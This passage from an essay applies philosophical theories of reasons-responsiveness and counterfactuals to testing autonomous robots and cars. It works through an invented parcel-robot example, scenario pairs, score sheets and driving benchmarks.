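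Supporters could accept the commitment, or return to motivating reasons and look for a new justification. Veluwenkamp prefers to drop the second premise and use the tracing condition to determine who is responsible. This seems right, because tracing already requires a person who understands the system and can answer for it. The second premise rests on what some supporters have written about tracking, and the tracking condition can still specify how a system should behave without it.

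If the tester follows Veluwenkamp here, the list doesn't need to say whose reason each one is. The woman in the robot's path gives everybody the same reason not to hit her. Agent-relativity will only occasionally change an expected response. Suppose a rival company's robot is stuck with a more urgent parcel, and ours could free it but would then deliver its own parcel late. Our robot should perhaps drive on if the company's promise to its own customer has special weight, but it should help if only the overall benefit counts. A tester who does not want to settle that dispute can accept either response.

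### When the reasons do not settle the matter

Kozlovski's main argument is that the relevant reasons often fail to determine one best action, even when we know all of them and weigh them properly. This is called reasons underdetermination. The philosopher Joseph Raz gives the example of someone choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. Neither career need be better than the other, but it would be odd to call them exactly equal. If they were equal, a slightly higher salary for lawyers should make law the better choice, and usually it wouldn't.

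We can sometimes compare things without a common unit. Justice has no formula like the πr²h we use to compare the volumes of two cylinders, but an immigration policy that rejects people because of their names is plainly less just than one with fair quotas. Comparison becomes a problem in closer cases, which Kozlovski thinks are common.

None of the existing proposals for tracking solves the problem. Restricting the system to normative reasons does not help, because these are often the reasons that fail to settle the choice. Limiting which reasons it considers does not help either, because the remaining reasons can still fail to settle it. Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio order reasons on a scale from proximal ones, such as an intention to steer right, to distal ones, such as a plan to get home safely. Under one simple rule they suggest, the system follows the most proximal reason that does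 not conflict with a more distal one. A driver called Lucy may take the wheel when she wants to, but the car takes it back if she fails to slow down for an obstruction. The rule works in Lucy's case because safety clearly comes first. Kozlovski's counterexample is an officer deciding how to deal with soldiers who have mutinied over unpaid wages. We could invent a number for each consideration and calculate the ideal punishment, but the precision would be false.

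An attempt to score driving decisions shows how much can depend on such numbers. Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, simulated a car behind a slow cyclist on a road whose markings forbid overtaking. The car could stay behind or pass with a small, medium or large gap. A policymaker, a driver and a cyclist each had a score Sᵢ(T) for every option T, and the total was

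S(T) = B(w) · Σ wᵢSᵢ(T),

where wᵢ is the weight given to each person and B(w) penalises unequal weights. B(w) is the same for every option, so for any given weights it cannot change which one comes first. With equal weights, the smallest gap scored highest and staying behind scored lowest. Small changes in the weights could put a different option first, and no option was best under every weighting. Few testers would want to defend the smallest gap as the only right answer, particularly as the interviewed experts had consistently put safety first.

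It makes more sense to accept a set of outputs. Suppose an elderly man is walking slowly ahead of the parcel robot, and there is room to pass. The tester first removes any option that would endanger him, such as squeezing past. Three remain, with invented scores for his comfort and for delivery time:

| Option | His comfort | Delivery time |
|---|---|---|
| Follow at a distance | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Pass with a metre to spare | 0.6 | 0.8 |
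| Stop until he is out of sight | 0.9 | 0 |

If comfort has weight w and time has weight 1 − w, following is best when w is above 0.625 and passing is best when w is below it. Reasonable people could choose a weight on either side, so E(x′) should contain both following and passing. The tester can leave out stopping because it is slower than following and no more comfortable for him. This comparison only requires ranking the two options on comfort and on time, so it is less vulnerable to Kozlovski's objection than the weighted total is.

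Suryana, Bierenga and colleagues (2026), in *CARE-Drive*, adopt part of this approach in a test of vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text. They give the model 13 kinds of reason and instruct it to always put avoiding physical harm first and weigh the rest against each other. But when choosing a model and prompt, they counted only "overtake" as correct, because a clear majority of experts had recommended it for the cyclist scenario. A model got no credit for obeying the law and staying behind the cyclist. Accepting both answers would be fairer when the experts disagree and the law forbids the majority's choice. A robot's design can also separate what is acceptable from what is best. *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (2026) proposes an architecture in which one module works out which types of action are permitted and another chooses the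 most effective action among them.

When the tester accepts a set of outputs for a scenario, the robot's original output may still be acceptable after an edit. In that case the edit has not supplied a sufficient reason to do otherwise, and the scenario falls outside S. If too many scenarios are like this, almost any robot could pass the test. The tester therefore needs plenty of cases in which one reason clearly outweighs the others, and should make each relevant change large enough to rule out the original output.

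Checking only that each output is in the acceptable set can also miss unfairness. Suppose the robot follows behind people on foot but always overtakes people in wheelchairs, even when the space and speed are the same. Both outputs are in the set, but there may be no good reason for the difference. So the tester should still compare scenarios that differ only in an irrelevant respect and check whether the robot chooses differently within the set.

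Kozlovski also discusses having the system flag underdetermined cases for a human, and notes that this could make the system much less useful if such cases are common. A parcel robot that called its operator about every slow walker would soon block the pavement, so "ask the operator" belongs in the set only when the robot can wait safely without getting in anyone's way.

### What a list leaves out

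Any list of the reasons a robot should respond to will omit something. *Decision-makers without Reasons*, Graff's 2026 doctoral thesis, makes a related argument about whether AI systems could be "functionally moral", which means responding to the morally salient features of a situation. Graff argues that we cannot trust them to do so across a wide range of situations, because they lack the uncodified skill of seeing which features are morally relevant. He thinks functionally moral systems may still be feasible in limited domains. This argument is separate from his claim that AI systems have no moral reasons of their own.

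The parcel robot example supports the argument to some extent. The colour of a coat is usually irrelevant, but it matters when the wearer is a crossing warden holding up her hand. A man on his knees may be tying his shoelace, proposing marriage or having a heart attack. Most adults would see at once what matters in each case, though they could not have listed in advance every case they would recognise. If nobody can codify this skill, nobody can program it as a set of rules.

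This does count against testers who treat their list as complete. If a robot responds to all six reasons on a list, that does not show it would respond to a seventh. But on Graff's view people have the skill in question, so testers can look at a recording of a street and notice what the list has missed, even if they could not have predicted it. A sensible precaution is to show scenes to people who did not write the list, including some who use the pavement differently from the engineers, and add what they notice to the list.

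It is less clear whether the argument counts against robots. A trained network does not work from written rules either, so it does not necessarily lack a skill just because the skill is uncodified. The wolf program shows that a network can learn the wrong feature, but not that every network must. We can test how well language models notice moral features. The argument is more convincing as a point about evidence, namely that passing scenarios drawn from a list gives us little reason to trust a robot in situations unlike any on the list.

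How limited a domain is depends more on what can happen there than on how simple the robot's task is. Delivering parcels is a narrow task, but almost anything can happen on a pavement. A warehouse that keeps people out is a much more limited domain, even if the robots inside do more complicated work. The tester can narrow the pavement domain by specifying the streets, hours, weather and top speed that the test covers. Telling the robot to stop whenever something unusual happens only partly solves the problem, because the robot would first have to recognise that the situation was unusual in a way that mattered.

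Utrecht University's *PhD defence Joris Graff* describes a framework Graff developed for weighing moral considerations. The moral rules are fixed, but which of them carries most weight depends on the situation and can be learned from people. This could help where people agree on the reasons but find it hard to say how much each should count, though it would not supply a reason that everyone had forgotten.

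### The parcel robot's list

The list below is an invented example for a robot that travels at walking speed on ordinary pavements in daylight. A real list would have to take account of local law. The example ranks reasons only where the ranking seems clear. Where it does not, the tester accepts any of the options mentioned that puts nobody in danger.

| Reason | What it calls for | What it outweighs | Left open |
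|---|---|---|---|
| A person is in the robot's path or about to enter it | Stop, or slow down and leave them room | Everything below | Which way to move when avoiding one person brings the robot closer to another |
| Something blocks the robot's view of where a person could step out | Slow down enough to stop within the distance it can see | Comfort and punctuality | Whether to wait, creep forward or turn back if the view stays blocked |
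| Someone needs the full width of the pavement, such as a wheelchair user | Pull aside or back up | Comfort of others and punctuality | Whether to go briefly onto an empty road, against the rules, to make room |
| The council has closed the street to robots | Take another route | Punctuality | Whether to finish crossing or turn back if the closure begins when the robot is halfway along |
| Someone walking ahead would find it unpleasant to have a robot close behind | Keep a distance | Punctuality | Whether to follow or to pass with a metre to spare |
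| The company has promised delivery by a certain time | Choose the quicker of the options that the other reasons allow | Nothing above | Whether urgently needed medicine justifies using a closed street |

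## Building the nearby scenarios

The first reason on the parcel robot's list is that a person is in its path or about to enter it. To test the robot's response to this reason, a tester must choose a particular person, distance and direction of movement, and the possible scenes are endless. Philosophers have long argued about which possible scenarios bear on what actually happened, and some of their answers work as practical rules for building a test.

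### What would happen and what might happen

A counterfactual is a statement about what would have happened in other circumstances. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019), the most popular philosophical account of counterfactuals is one that David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker developed at about the same time. To decide whether a glass would have broken if it had dropped, we consider only the closest scenarios, which differ from the actual one no more than the drop requires. We ignore scenarios in which a wizard has made the glass indestructible, because they differ more than that. Lewis measured closeness by similarity to the actual scenario.

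Several scenarios can tie for closest. If we set aside cases in which no scenario is closest, Lewis's view comes to this:

- If A were true, C *would* be true: C holds in all the closest scenarios in which A holds.
- If A were true, C *might* be true: C holds in at least one of them.

Suppose the composers Bizet and Verdi had been compatriots. Bizet might have been Italian, or Verdi might have been French, but on Lewis's view it is false that Bizet *would* have been Italian. Stalnaker disagreed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Debates over Counterfactual Principles*, he held that two scenarios can't tie for closest, attributed the Bizet case to vagueness about which scenario is closest, and took "might" to express what we don't know.

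A tester can leave that dispute open but still needs to distinguish what the robot would have done from what it might have done. The woman in the doorway could have stepped out quickly or slowly, 1.8 or 2.2 metres ahead of the robot, and none of these versions is obviously the closest to a morning on which she stayed put. If the robot stops in one staged version, that shows only that it might have stopped. To say that it would have stopped, we need it to stop in all the versions, or at least in a good sample of them. *'Put the Car on the Stand'* (Judson, Elacqua and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool for investigating the program behind a simulated car crash. An investigator can give the other car a range of positions and ask whether the program would take a given action at every position or might take it at one or more of them. The tool finds the answer by logical proof, without running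 the scenes one by one.

Adding a detail can also reverse a counterfactual. A match would have lit if someone had struck it, but not if they had struck it in a room without oxygen. Similarly, the robot should stop if the woman steps out, drive on if she steps out behind a glass barrier, but stop if the barrier has a gap she is about to walk through. The tester therefore has to write the expected response for each complete scene and can't work it out by combining the responses to its parts.

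Similarity is a vague notion, as Lewis accepted, so it is better to define a nearby scenario by writing down which facts stay fixed and which one changes. Counting the pixels that differ between two camera images is a bad measure of similarity. A toddler's head appearing above a wheelie bin should stop the robot, even though it alters very few pixels. A change from grey sky to blue alters a large share of them but usually doesn't affect the robot's reasons for acting.

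### Keeping the past as it was

Lewis first proposed that we judge closeness by overall similarity, and Kit Fine objected with an example about President Nixon. Suppose Nixon had a button that would launch nuclear missiles, and never pressed it. It seems true that if he had, there would have been a nuclear war. But a scenario in which he presses it and a short circuit stops the launch is much more like our world than one with a nuclear war, so the proposal wrongly implies that there would have been no war.

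Lewis replied in 1979 by ranking the criteria for nearness. The first priority is to avoid large violations of the laws of nature, the second is to match the actual course of events exactly over as much of space and time as possible, and the third is to avoid small violations. Rough resemblance counts for little or nothing. In the nearest scenario, history runs exactly as it did until shortly before Nixon presses the button, a small "miracle" leads him to press it, and events then follow the laws of nature. Elga argued in *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence* that in many ordinary cases Lewis's analysis fails to make later events depend on earlier ones and not the other way round. A newer approach uses causal models instead of the ranking. The modeller cuts the links between an event and its causes, sets the event by hand and recalculates only what depends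 on it.

A tester can copy the scene up to a moment shortly before the robot's decision, move the woman into the path, and change whatever depends on her position, such as her shadow and the laser scanner's readings. The weather, the robot's speed and the contents of its memory stay the same.

Suppose the tester instead asked what would have brought the woman out of the doorway, and decided it must have been a busier morning. The edited scene would then contain a crowd, and the robot might have slowed long before it reached her. If it stopped, nobody could tell whether it had responded to the woman or to the crowd.

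The timing of the change needs some care. If the woman appears in the path from one camera image to the next, a program that tracks movement will receive a sequence that no real street could produce. Starting the change two seconds earlier gives the program twenty images of her approach if the camera takes ten a second. But if the change starts much earlier, the robot may already be somewhere else when she arrives, making the two runs harder to compare.

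Chance events that don't depend on the edit should stay the same too. If you decline to bet on heads and the coin lands heads, most people would say that you would have won if you had bet, because they keep the result of the toss fixed. Lewis admitted he did not know what to make of such cases. But in a simulator, a cyclist who happened to swerve in the original scene should still swerve in the edited one, even though the simulator would by default draw new random numbers for him.

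### Pairs that differ in one respect

The basic unit of the test is a pair of scenarios, x and x′, that differ in one fact and its effects. A relevant change should alter the robot's output, while an irrelevant one should not. Making neither change, either one, or both gives four scenes. The table compares the expected responses with the behaviour of four badly designed robots.

| | Doorway, dark coat | Doorway, red coat | In the path, dark coat | In the path, red coat |
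|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected response | Drive on | Drive on | Stop | Stop |
| Robot that always stops | Stop | Stop | Stop | Stop |
| Robot that never stops | Drive on | Drive on | Drive on | Drive on |
| Robot that stops for anything red | Drive on | Stop | Drive on | Stop |
| Robot that recognises only people in dark coats | Drive on | Drive on | Stop | Drive on |

The robot that always stops passes every scene with a person in the path. Its output also stays the same after each change of coat, so it would pass a test that checked only for steadiness. It fails the doorway scenes, where the right response is to drive on. The robot in the last row responds correctly when the woman in the dark coat steps out, and it ignores the change of coat in the doorway. It fails only the fourth scene, so irrelevant changes are worth making both in scenes where the robot has a reason to stop and in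 scenes where it has none.

In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) use both kinds of change to evaluate driving policies. One measure is how steady the car's planned path stays when they remove a pedestrian who required no reaction. Another is how much safer the plan becomes when a pedestrian who does require a reaction is visible to the policy. A policy that cannot detect pedestrians gets a perfect score on the first measure and zero on the second.

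An edit to a scene may not change what the robot has reason to do. Adding a pedestrian, for example, gives a car no reason to stop if it was about to turn off anyway. Yang and colleagues check for this by running each policy with the pedestrian removed. They count the scene as needing a reaction only if the resulting plan would have brought the car within a metre of where the pedestrian actually went. In most of their recordings from Singapore the car was standing still, so they also told the policies that it was moving at 4 or 8 metres per second. Even then, only 787 of 4,428 combinations of scene, speed and policy needed a reaction. A tester who simply collected scenes with pedestrians nearby would therefore have far fewer useful tests of responsiveness than scenes.

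A tester can separate rival explanations with a few well-chosen pairs. In an example from Judson and colleagues, a self-driving car without right of way enters a junction because another car is signalling a right turn. The other car goes straight on and they collide. The program may have been reasonable, reckless, or designed to cause crashes whenever it could do so without obviously breaking traffic law. All three programs would have acted the same way in the actual scene, but two counterfactual questions distinguish them. Could a different signal have made the car wait? And if it had arrived first, with the other car not signalling a turn, would it have waited in order to lure the other car into its path? The answers are yes and no for the reasonable program, no and no for the reckless one, and no and yes for the one designed to cause crashes.

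### Staging scenes on a real pavement

A physical trial tests the robot's real cameras and brakes, along with the effect of any mud on its scanner. Its main limitation is that using a person would be unsafe, so the tester will often use a dummy on a moving platform. A robot that stops might be responding to the platform and might not stop for a person, while one that fails to stop for a dummy might still stop for a person. The tester can run the platform empty to check whether the robot stops for the platform alone, though it arguably should.

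Changing only one thing is also hard outdoors. If the tester runs all the scenes without the dummy in the morning and all those with it in the afternoon, the sun will have moved and the battery will have drained. Running the two versions in random order keeps these changes from coinciding with the dummy's presence. Physical trials are slow, so they are best for confirming a sample of what a faster method has found.

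### Simulators and an early example

In a simulator, a tester can restore the same moment as often as necessary and change one object in it. Hart and Knoll (2020) used this approach in *Counterfactual Policy Evaluation for Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving*. They trained a policy to merge onto a motorway in simulation, and it collided in 48% of attempts. Before letting it act, they made copies of the current traffic, changed one nearby car in each so that it braked, kept its speed or accelerated, and ran the simulation for one second. If the policy collided in too many of these copies, a conventional driving program took over.

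When no collisions were allowed in the copies, the learned policy drove 76% of the time, and the car had no collisions in the 250 attempts that followed. The conventional program contributed to this result, so it applies to the two together, not to the learned policy alone.

By design, the replaced cars did not react to anything around them, which let Hart and Knoll trace any difference in the outcome to the one change they had made. But real drivers usually brake when someone merges in front of them. A simulated car that accelerates regardless may cause a collision that no policy could have avoided, so avoiding it can't be the expected response. Simulated images may also differ from what a real camera produces, so a failure may be due to the graphics, and a success may not carry over to real roads.

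### Edited recordings

An edited recording keeps the look of the real street, but it can't react to what the robot does. If the robot brakes, the next image still shows what the camera recorded as the robot drove on, so this method works well for testing single decisions but poorly for a whole encounter.

*Causal Agents* (Roelofs, Sun and colleagues, 2022), from Google and Waymo, was an early benchmark of this kind. It used recordings that Waymo's system had already converted into lists of moving objects, so a car could be deleted without leaving traces in an image. Five people reviewed each scene and marked every road user who might have influenced how Waymo's car drove. A road user counted as relevant if at least one person marked it, and on average only 13% of road users were relevant. The researchers then deleted the others and reran models that predict the car's path. Each model produced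 six candidate paths, and its error was the average distance between the real path and the best candidate.

The error changed by an average of 25% to 38% of its original size, depending on the model. These averages include decreases as well as increases, and the average error rose by only 2% to 8%. Still, deletions that should have made no difference often made one, and in a few scenes the error changed by several metres.

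The benchmark also shows why the size of an edit matters. Deleting all the irrelevant road users changed the error by 13.1 cm on average, almost as much as the 14.5 cm from deleting all the relevant ones. But there were far more irrelevant road users to delete. When the researchers deleted equal numbers, the irrelevant deletions changed the error by only 5.1 cm. Nearly empty scenes may have been rare in the training data, so the mass deletions probably tested both whether the models ignored irrelevant road users and whether they could handle an unusually empty street.

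Deleting one road user at a time can mislead the tester, as Roelofs and colleagues point out. If two pedestrians are blocking the way, removing either one leaves the other, and the car should still stop. The tester has to judge whether the edit changes the reasons in the scene as a whole, rather than whether the deleted person was important.

Camera images are harder to edit cleanly. Yang and colleagues cut pedestrians out of photographs and had a program fill the gap with plausible background. A separate detection program found the pedestrian in all the original images and still found one in 8.5% of the edited ones. To measure the effect of the filling itself, they pasted similar patches onto empty road, which changed the plans 5% to 17% as much as removing a pedestrian did. This control is sensible for any test with edited images. Some policies used several cameras, so the researchers kept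 only scenes in which no unedited camera showed the pedestrian. Otherwise the policy would have received contradictory images of the same street.

Their irrelevant change is more questionable. They darkened the images to look like night, reasoning that this should not change the correct plan. But poor light is a reason to drive more slowly, and the detector found the pedestrian in only about 90% of the darkened images, so a policy that slowed down might have been responding to a reason. Changing the colour of a coat or the wording of a shop sign would be a smaller edit and less likely to introduce a reason to change the plan.

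### How far to go

If the woman stands two centimetres further back in the doorway and the robot drives on as before, we learn almost nothing. If the street is flooded and she approaches in a canoe, the robot may fail only because it has never encountered a canoe. That failure would matter in a town that floods, but we would learn little from it about how the robot handled the encounter on a dry morning.

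One objection is that even the nearest scenarios are irrelevant. Sartorio, who explains responsibility by an action's actual causes, imagines two men who each shoot an enemy out of revenge. Frank would have held back if he had learned that his enemy had five children to feed, and Insensitive Frank would not. Neither enemy has children, so what happened seems the same in both cases, and it is hard to see how something that never happened could make only one of them responsible. Hu replies in *Reasons-Responsiveness and the Challenge of Irrelevance* that responsiveness gives us information about the action's causal history. This reply is quite convincing for robots. Two parcel robots may drive identically along an empty pavement, one because it checked for people and found none, the other because it never checks. Putting a woman in the path is one way to find out which process was running.

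A scenario's distance from the actual situation can also be a result. In *Reasons-responsiveness and degrees of responsibility*, Coates and Swenson (2012) describe two people who break a promise to collect a friend from the airport. Marcia is depressed and struggles to leave the sofa, while Thomas wants to watch a film. Either would have gone out to claim a million dollars, so both are weakly reactive to reasons, but Marcia seems less to blame. Coates and Swenson propose that how reactive someone is depends on how close the nearest scenario is in which they have sufficient reason to act differently and do so. Thomas might have gone to the airport for a small extra incentive, whereas Marcia would have needed a large one.

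A tester can strengthen one reason in steps to find how strong it must be before the robot responds. One robot might stop when a person enters its path, and another only when four people are standing there. Both respond to the reason in at least one scenario, but the second needs a scenario much further from the original. A single extreme scenario would show that both robots respond, but not where the response begins.

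How far the steps should go depends on the purpose of the test. To judge what the robot did on one morning, the tester can use scenarios close to what happened then. If the test is for a licence to use the pavement, the scenarios should cover everything likely to happen on the streets and in the weather that the licence allows, including rare events.

### How many scenarios

Suppose the tester describes a scene by 20 yes-or-no features, such as whether a person is in the path, whether the ground is wet and whether a van is parked at the kerb. These features have 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations. At one minute per run, testing them all nonstop would take almost two years.

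Fortunately, many faults depend on only one or two features, for example a robot that fails to recognise people when the ground is wet. Eight scenarios are enough to include every pair of values for every two features. In scenario 1, every feature is present. Each feature is also present in three of the other seven scenarios, with a different set of three for each feature. There are 35 ways to choose three scenarios from seven, which is plenty for 20 features. For any two features, A and B:

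- Both are present in scenario 1.
- Their sets of three differ, so A is present without B in at least one scenario, and B without A in at least one other.
- Their sets include at most six of the seven scenarios, so both are absent in at least one.

These eight scenarios differ from one another in many features, so the tester can't tell which feature caused a failure. But the tester can use each scenario as a starting point and change one feature at a time. With 20 changes per scenario, that makes 160 pairs and 168 runs, including the eight starting points, which is manageable in a simulator.

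The arithmetic assumes that two values are enough for each feature and that all the combinations are possible. "Person in a wheelchair" can't be present when "person" is absent, so a real plan needs adjustment. More seriously, eight scenarios can't include every three-way combination of the listed features. A robot that misses people only when they are carrying a box in low sun on wet ground could pass all eight. The method also doesn't test features that nobody thought to list.

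Covering the combinations can reveal faults, but it does not measure how often the robot fails. To estimate that, the tester needs a random sample of the situations the robot will meet. The 3/n limit for repeated runs of one scene applies here too, so after 300 independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. One failure would raise the bound to about 1.6%. A bound of 0.1% takes roughly 3,000 trials without a failure. Even 1% may be far too high, since a robot that must give way to 200 people a day would fail about twice a day at that rate.

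Several things can make the bound meaningless. Running a deterministic program 300 times on one identical scene counts as a single trial. If the 300 trials are ten near-copies of each of 30 scenes, and the copies always succeed or fail together, there are only 30 independent trials and the bound is about 9.5%. The scenes must also have the same mix of situations that the robot will face in use, so a sample from quiet streets gives no bound for a market day. If the engineers repair the software after a failure, the result is a new mechanism, and the earlier successes don't automatically count towards its bound.

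The trials must also contain the reason in question, because 300 trials on empty pavements can't show whether the robot stops for people. Yang and colleagues needed at most 14 images per policy to determine whether the change in lighting altered its plan more than removing the pedestrian did. But they estimated that five of the six policies would each need between 57 and 1,326 images to establish whether seeing a pedestrian made the plan safer, because so few of the images called for a reaction.

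## Scoring the pattern of responses

After the runs, the tester has several hundred outputs, each either inside or outside the acceptable set. The simplest score is the percentage inside it, but this is a poor guide to what is wrong with the robot. It doesn't distinguish failing to detect a person from detecting one and driving towards them anyway, and a fault that affects only a few people barely changes it.

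### Measuring detection and reaction

When the parcel robot keeps driving towards somebody, its output does not show whether the recognising step r or the acting step a failed. Fixing r may require more training images, while fixing a may require a different planner. To tell which step failed, the tester needs evidence of what the robot registered.

Fischer and Ravizza would look for such evidence in their imagined interview. A robot's nearest equivalent is its perception log, which records the objects the software registered, with their labels, positions and expected paths. The software writes this log during the run, whereas a person questioned afterwards may claim to have noticed something he missed. But an interviewer can ask about situations that never arose, and why one reason is stronger than another. The tester has to run those situations instead. If the robot registers one pedestrian,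 the tester can add a second and see whether the log lists both.

A correct entry in the log does not prove that the robot treated the person as a reason to stop, since the software might write the entry to a file that the planner never reads. If the planner gives each option a score, the tester can check whether the score for driving on is lower when the person is there. Some robots use a single network that turns images directly into movements and may keep neither a log entry nor option scores. If both are missing and there is no other evidence from inside the network, the tester can score only f as a whole.

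The tester should also set deadlines before the first run. Uber's self-driving system registered an object 5.6 seconds before the car hit Elaine Herzberg but identified an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, so whether it counts as having detected the hazard depends on the deadline. A sensible rule for the parcel robot is to count a reason as detected only if the robot recognises it early enough to respond.

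Scoring also needs to cover how long a response lasts, because a robot can start to respond correctly and then stop too soon. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the driverless taxi company Waymo told the US road safety regulator that its cars would stop for a school bus with flashing red lights but sometimes drive on before the lights had gone off. A test that recorded only whether the car stopped would have counted this as a success. A reason can also still apply after the robot loses sight of its source. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* mentions a collision in which a Waymo car followed a police officer's directions before something temporarily blocked its view of the officer.

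Suppose there are N relevant changes, the robot detects the reason in D of them, and it acts correctly in A of those D. Then:

- detection rate = D/N
- reaction rate = A/D
- response rate = A/N = (D/N) × (A/D)

The reaction rate leaves out reasons the robot missed, because those cases don't show what it would have done if it had detected them.

### The parcel robot's score sheet

In this invented test, each of 200 relevant changes puts a person in the robot's path. The robot detects 188 of them and gives way to 180. All 12 people it misses are wheelchair users, who appear in 15 of the scenes.

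| Person in the path | Scenes | Detected | Acted on | Detection rate | Reaction rate | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheelchair user | 15 | 3 | 3 | 20% | 100% | 20% |
| Anyone else | 185 | 185 | 177 | 100% | 95.7% | 95.7% |
| Total | 200 | 188 | 180 | 94% | 95.7% | 90% |

The tester also makes 200 irrelevant changes, such as repainting a shop sign, and 12 of them (6%) alter the robot's action. Subtracting this rate from the response rate gives a rough measure of how well the robot distinguishes reasons from other changes, here 90 − 6 = 84 percentage points. A robot that halted at every change would score zero.

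The totals all look respectable, and a reader couldn't tell from any of them that the robot misses four out of five wheelchair users. They also depend on how many wheelchair users the tester happened to include. The same robot would have a detection rate of 100% in a test without wheelchair users and 60% in a test where half the people used wheelchairs, so the 94% reflects the choice of scenes as well as the robot's abilities.

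Luck is not a plausible explanation for this pattern. If the 12 misses had fallen at random among the 200 scenes, the chance of all of them involving wheelchair users would have been far less than one in a trillion. But 15 scenes are too few to pin down the detection rate for wheelchair users, which could plausibly be 5% or 45%, so the tester should stage more of them. The tester should also stage more scenes to check any weaker pattern before believing it, because sorting the results by clothing, height, weather and enough other features will eventually turn up a group with a bad score by luck alone.

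### Three standards, three verdicts

The robot is not strongly reasons-responsive. It failed to respond to 20 sufficient reasons, and one failure would have been enough to show this. No finite number of successes could have shown that it met the standard, since it might always have failed in the next scene.

The robot's decision mechanism is weakly reasons-responsive, because the robot gave way to at least one person and did so because the person was there. Its low rate of response to irrelevant changes supports the claim that the person's presence was the reason. One good case is enough to show that a mechanism meets this standard, so no number of failures can quite rule it out.

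The moderate standard is harder to apply. The robot easily meets the requirement to react to at least one reason. It recognises many reasons, including moral ones, since the risk of injuring somebody is a moral reason to stop. But the reasons it recognises must also form an understandable pattern, and 188 detections do not form one simply because there are many. McKenna makes this point with Edwina, whose decision whether to help Edward depends on whether he is wearing a Yankees cap, has just been singing a Beatles song or smells of garlic. More considerations of this kind would not make her easier to understand.

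We can state the robot's pattern in a sentence and use it to predict the next failure, and an engineer might trace it to a shortage of wheelchair users in the training images. But that would only explain how the gap arose. For the ticket buyer who refuses to pay $5 million but would pay $6 million, we need an explanation of how the difference in price makes a difference to the reasons for buying. There is no such explanation of why a robot should give way to people who are standing but not to people who are sitting down. I would fail the robot on this ground, but Fischer and Ravizza allow for some mistakes and leave how many to judgement, so someone else could reasonably pass it.

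### Tony's blind spot

Todd and Tognazzini used this kind of uncertainty to build a counterexample to the moderate standard. Tony slaps you to amuse a friend. The pain it causes you is a reason not to do it, but there is no possible scenario in which the same mechanism operates and Tony recognises that reason. He does recognise the pain of Jessica, Brian and everybody else as a reason not to slap them, and sometimes refrains because of it.

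Todd and Tognazzini think that Tony is not morally responsible for slapping you, since it seems unfair to blame him for ignoring a reason he could not have recognised. They then present a dilemma:

- If Tony's pattern of recognition is understandable, he meets the moderate standard, and the theory makes him responsible for slapping you.
- If the pattern is not understandable, his mechanism fails the standard altogether. The theory then excuses him for slapping Jessica too, even though he knows perfectly well that it will hurt her.

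The parcel robot raises the same problem, because a single verdict on its whole mechanism is too coarse. If we pass the mechanism, we credit it with responsiveness even in the scenes where it drives at a wheelchair user it has not detected. If we fail it, we lose the distinction between those scenes and the eight in which it detected somebody and drove on regardless. The practical consequences differ from Tony's case, since his blind spot excuses him, while the robot's is a defect that its makers have to repair.

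Todd and Tognazzini consider three ways to fix the theory. One is to treat receptivity as all-or-nothing, so that anyone who can recognise some reasons can recognise them all. They find this implausible even for people, because it rules out by definition that someone could be blind to only certain reasons. It looks less plausible still for robots, since the score sheet shows detection rates of 100% and 20% in the same test.

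A more modest repair applies the claim only within a type of reason. Suppose a friend admits that he should not have broken a promise to Jim, but says he cannot see why breaking a promise to Jill was wrong. We would suspect he was being obstinate, because he evidently understands what a promise is. On this view Tony could not exist as described, since your pain and Jessica's are reasons of the same type. But Randolph Clarke pointed out that the counterexample still works if Tony cannot recognise any reasons of one type. He might recognise every reason except those about pain, and then slap someone when pain is the only reason not to.

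It is also unclear where one type ends and the next begins for a robot, since a network may group images quite differently from the way we group reasons. If "a person is in the path" is a single type, the score sheet refutes the claim. If wheelchair users are a separate type, the claim can still hold, but it gives no assurance about them. The idea is still useful as a requirement for the robot, though not as an assumption about it. The tester can require a high detection rate for every group of people within a type, and fail the robot if the rate for any group is too low.

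Todd and Tognazzini prefer to repair this by adding a condition, receptivity to the actual reason. There must be at least one scenario in which the same mechanism operates, the same sufficient reason is present, and the agent recognises that reason. Tony fails this condition when he slaps you and meets it when he slaps Jessica, which is the right result in both cases.

A tester should adopt this repair with two adjustments. First, the repair applies only where a sufficient reason was present, and there was none on the original clear morning. The tester should therefore treat each scene with a person in the path as the actual situation in turn, and ask whether the robot could recognise that person. Second, the tester should require more than one success. The parcel robot detected three of 15 wheelchair users, but it may well have been able to detect each of the other 12 in some light or from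 some angle. That would satisfy the condition as written, even though the robot missed most of the wheelchair users.

Suppose the robot drives at a dummy in a wheelchair. The tester leaves the dummy in the path and runs the scene 50 more times, varying the light, the background and the direction of approach. If the robot detects the dummy in 48 of these runs, it has the ability to do so and the original miss was bad luck, but if it detects the dummy in only ten, it has a systematic problem detecting it. McKenna credits the philosopher Ishtiyaque Haji with a similar proposal for people, which is to keep the reason the same and change the person's background beliefs.

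### Is reactivity all of a piece?

Tony's case depends on his recognising some reasons but not others. Fischer and Ravizza do not allow a similar gap in the reasons an agent can act on. They hold that a mechanism that can react to one reason can react to any, so they take a single reaction as evidence of an "executive power" to act on the actual reason.

Mele objects with the example of Fred, whose agoraphobia has kept him indoors for ten years despite his family's efforts to help. Fred misses his daughter's wedding. He fears fire even more than going out, so if his house had been on fire that day, he would have left it and then gone to the wedding. Fred can therefore react to one sufficient reason, and the theory implies that he is responsible for staying at home. Mele doubts that he is, because Fred is not to blame for the phobia and it takes something as frightening as a fire to overcome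 it.

In their reply, Fischer and Ravizza accept that Fred is responsible, but they distinguish responsibility from blame and would not be inclined to blame him. His urge to stay inside is strong but not irresistible, and they want to distinguish him from someone whose urge is irresistible or whose brain a manipulator controls. They add that the drastic incentive he needs could help explain why he deserves no blame.

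McKenna criticised the theory on similar grounds. One remedy he suggested was to strengthen the reactivity condition enough to exclude cases like Fred's, while still requiring less reactivity than receptivity. He reported Mele's warning that it would be hard to say how much less.

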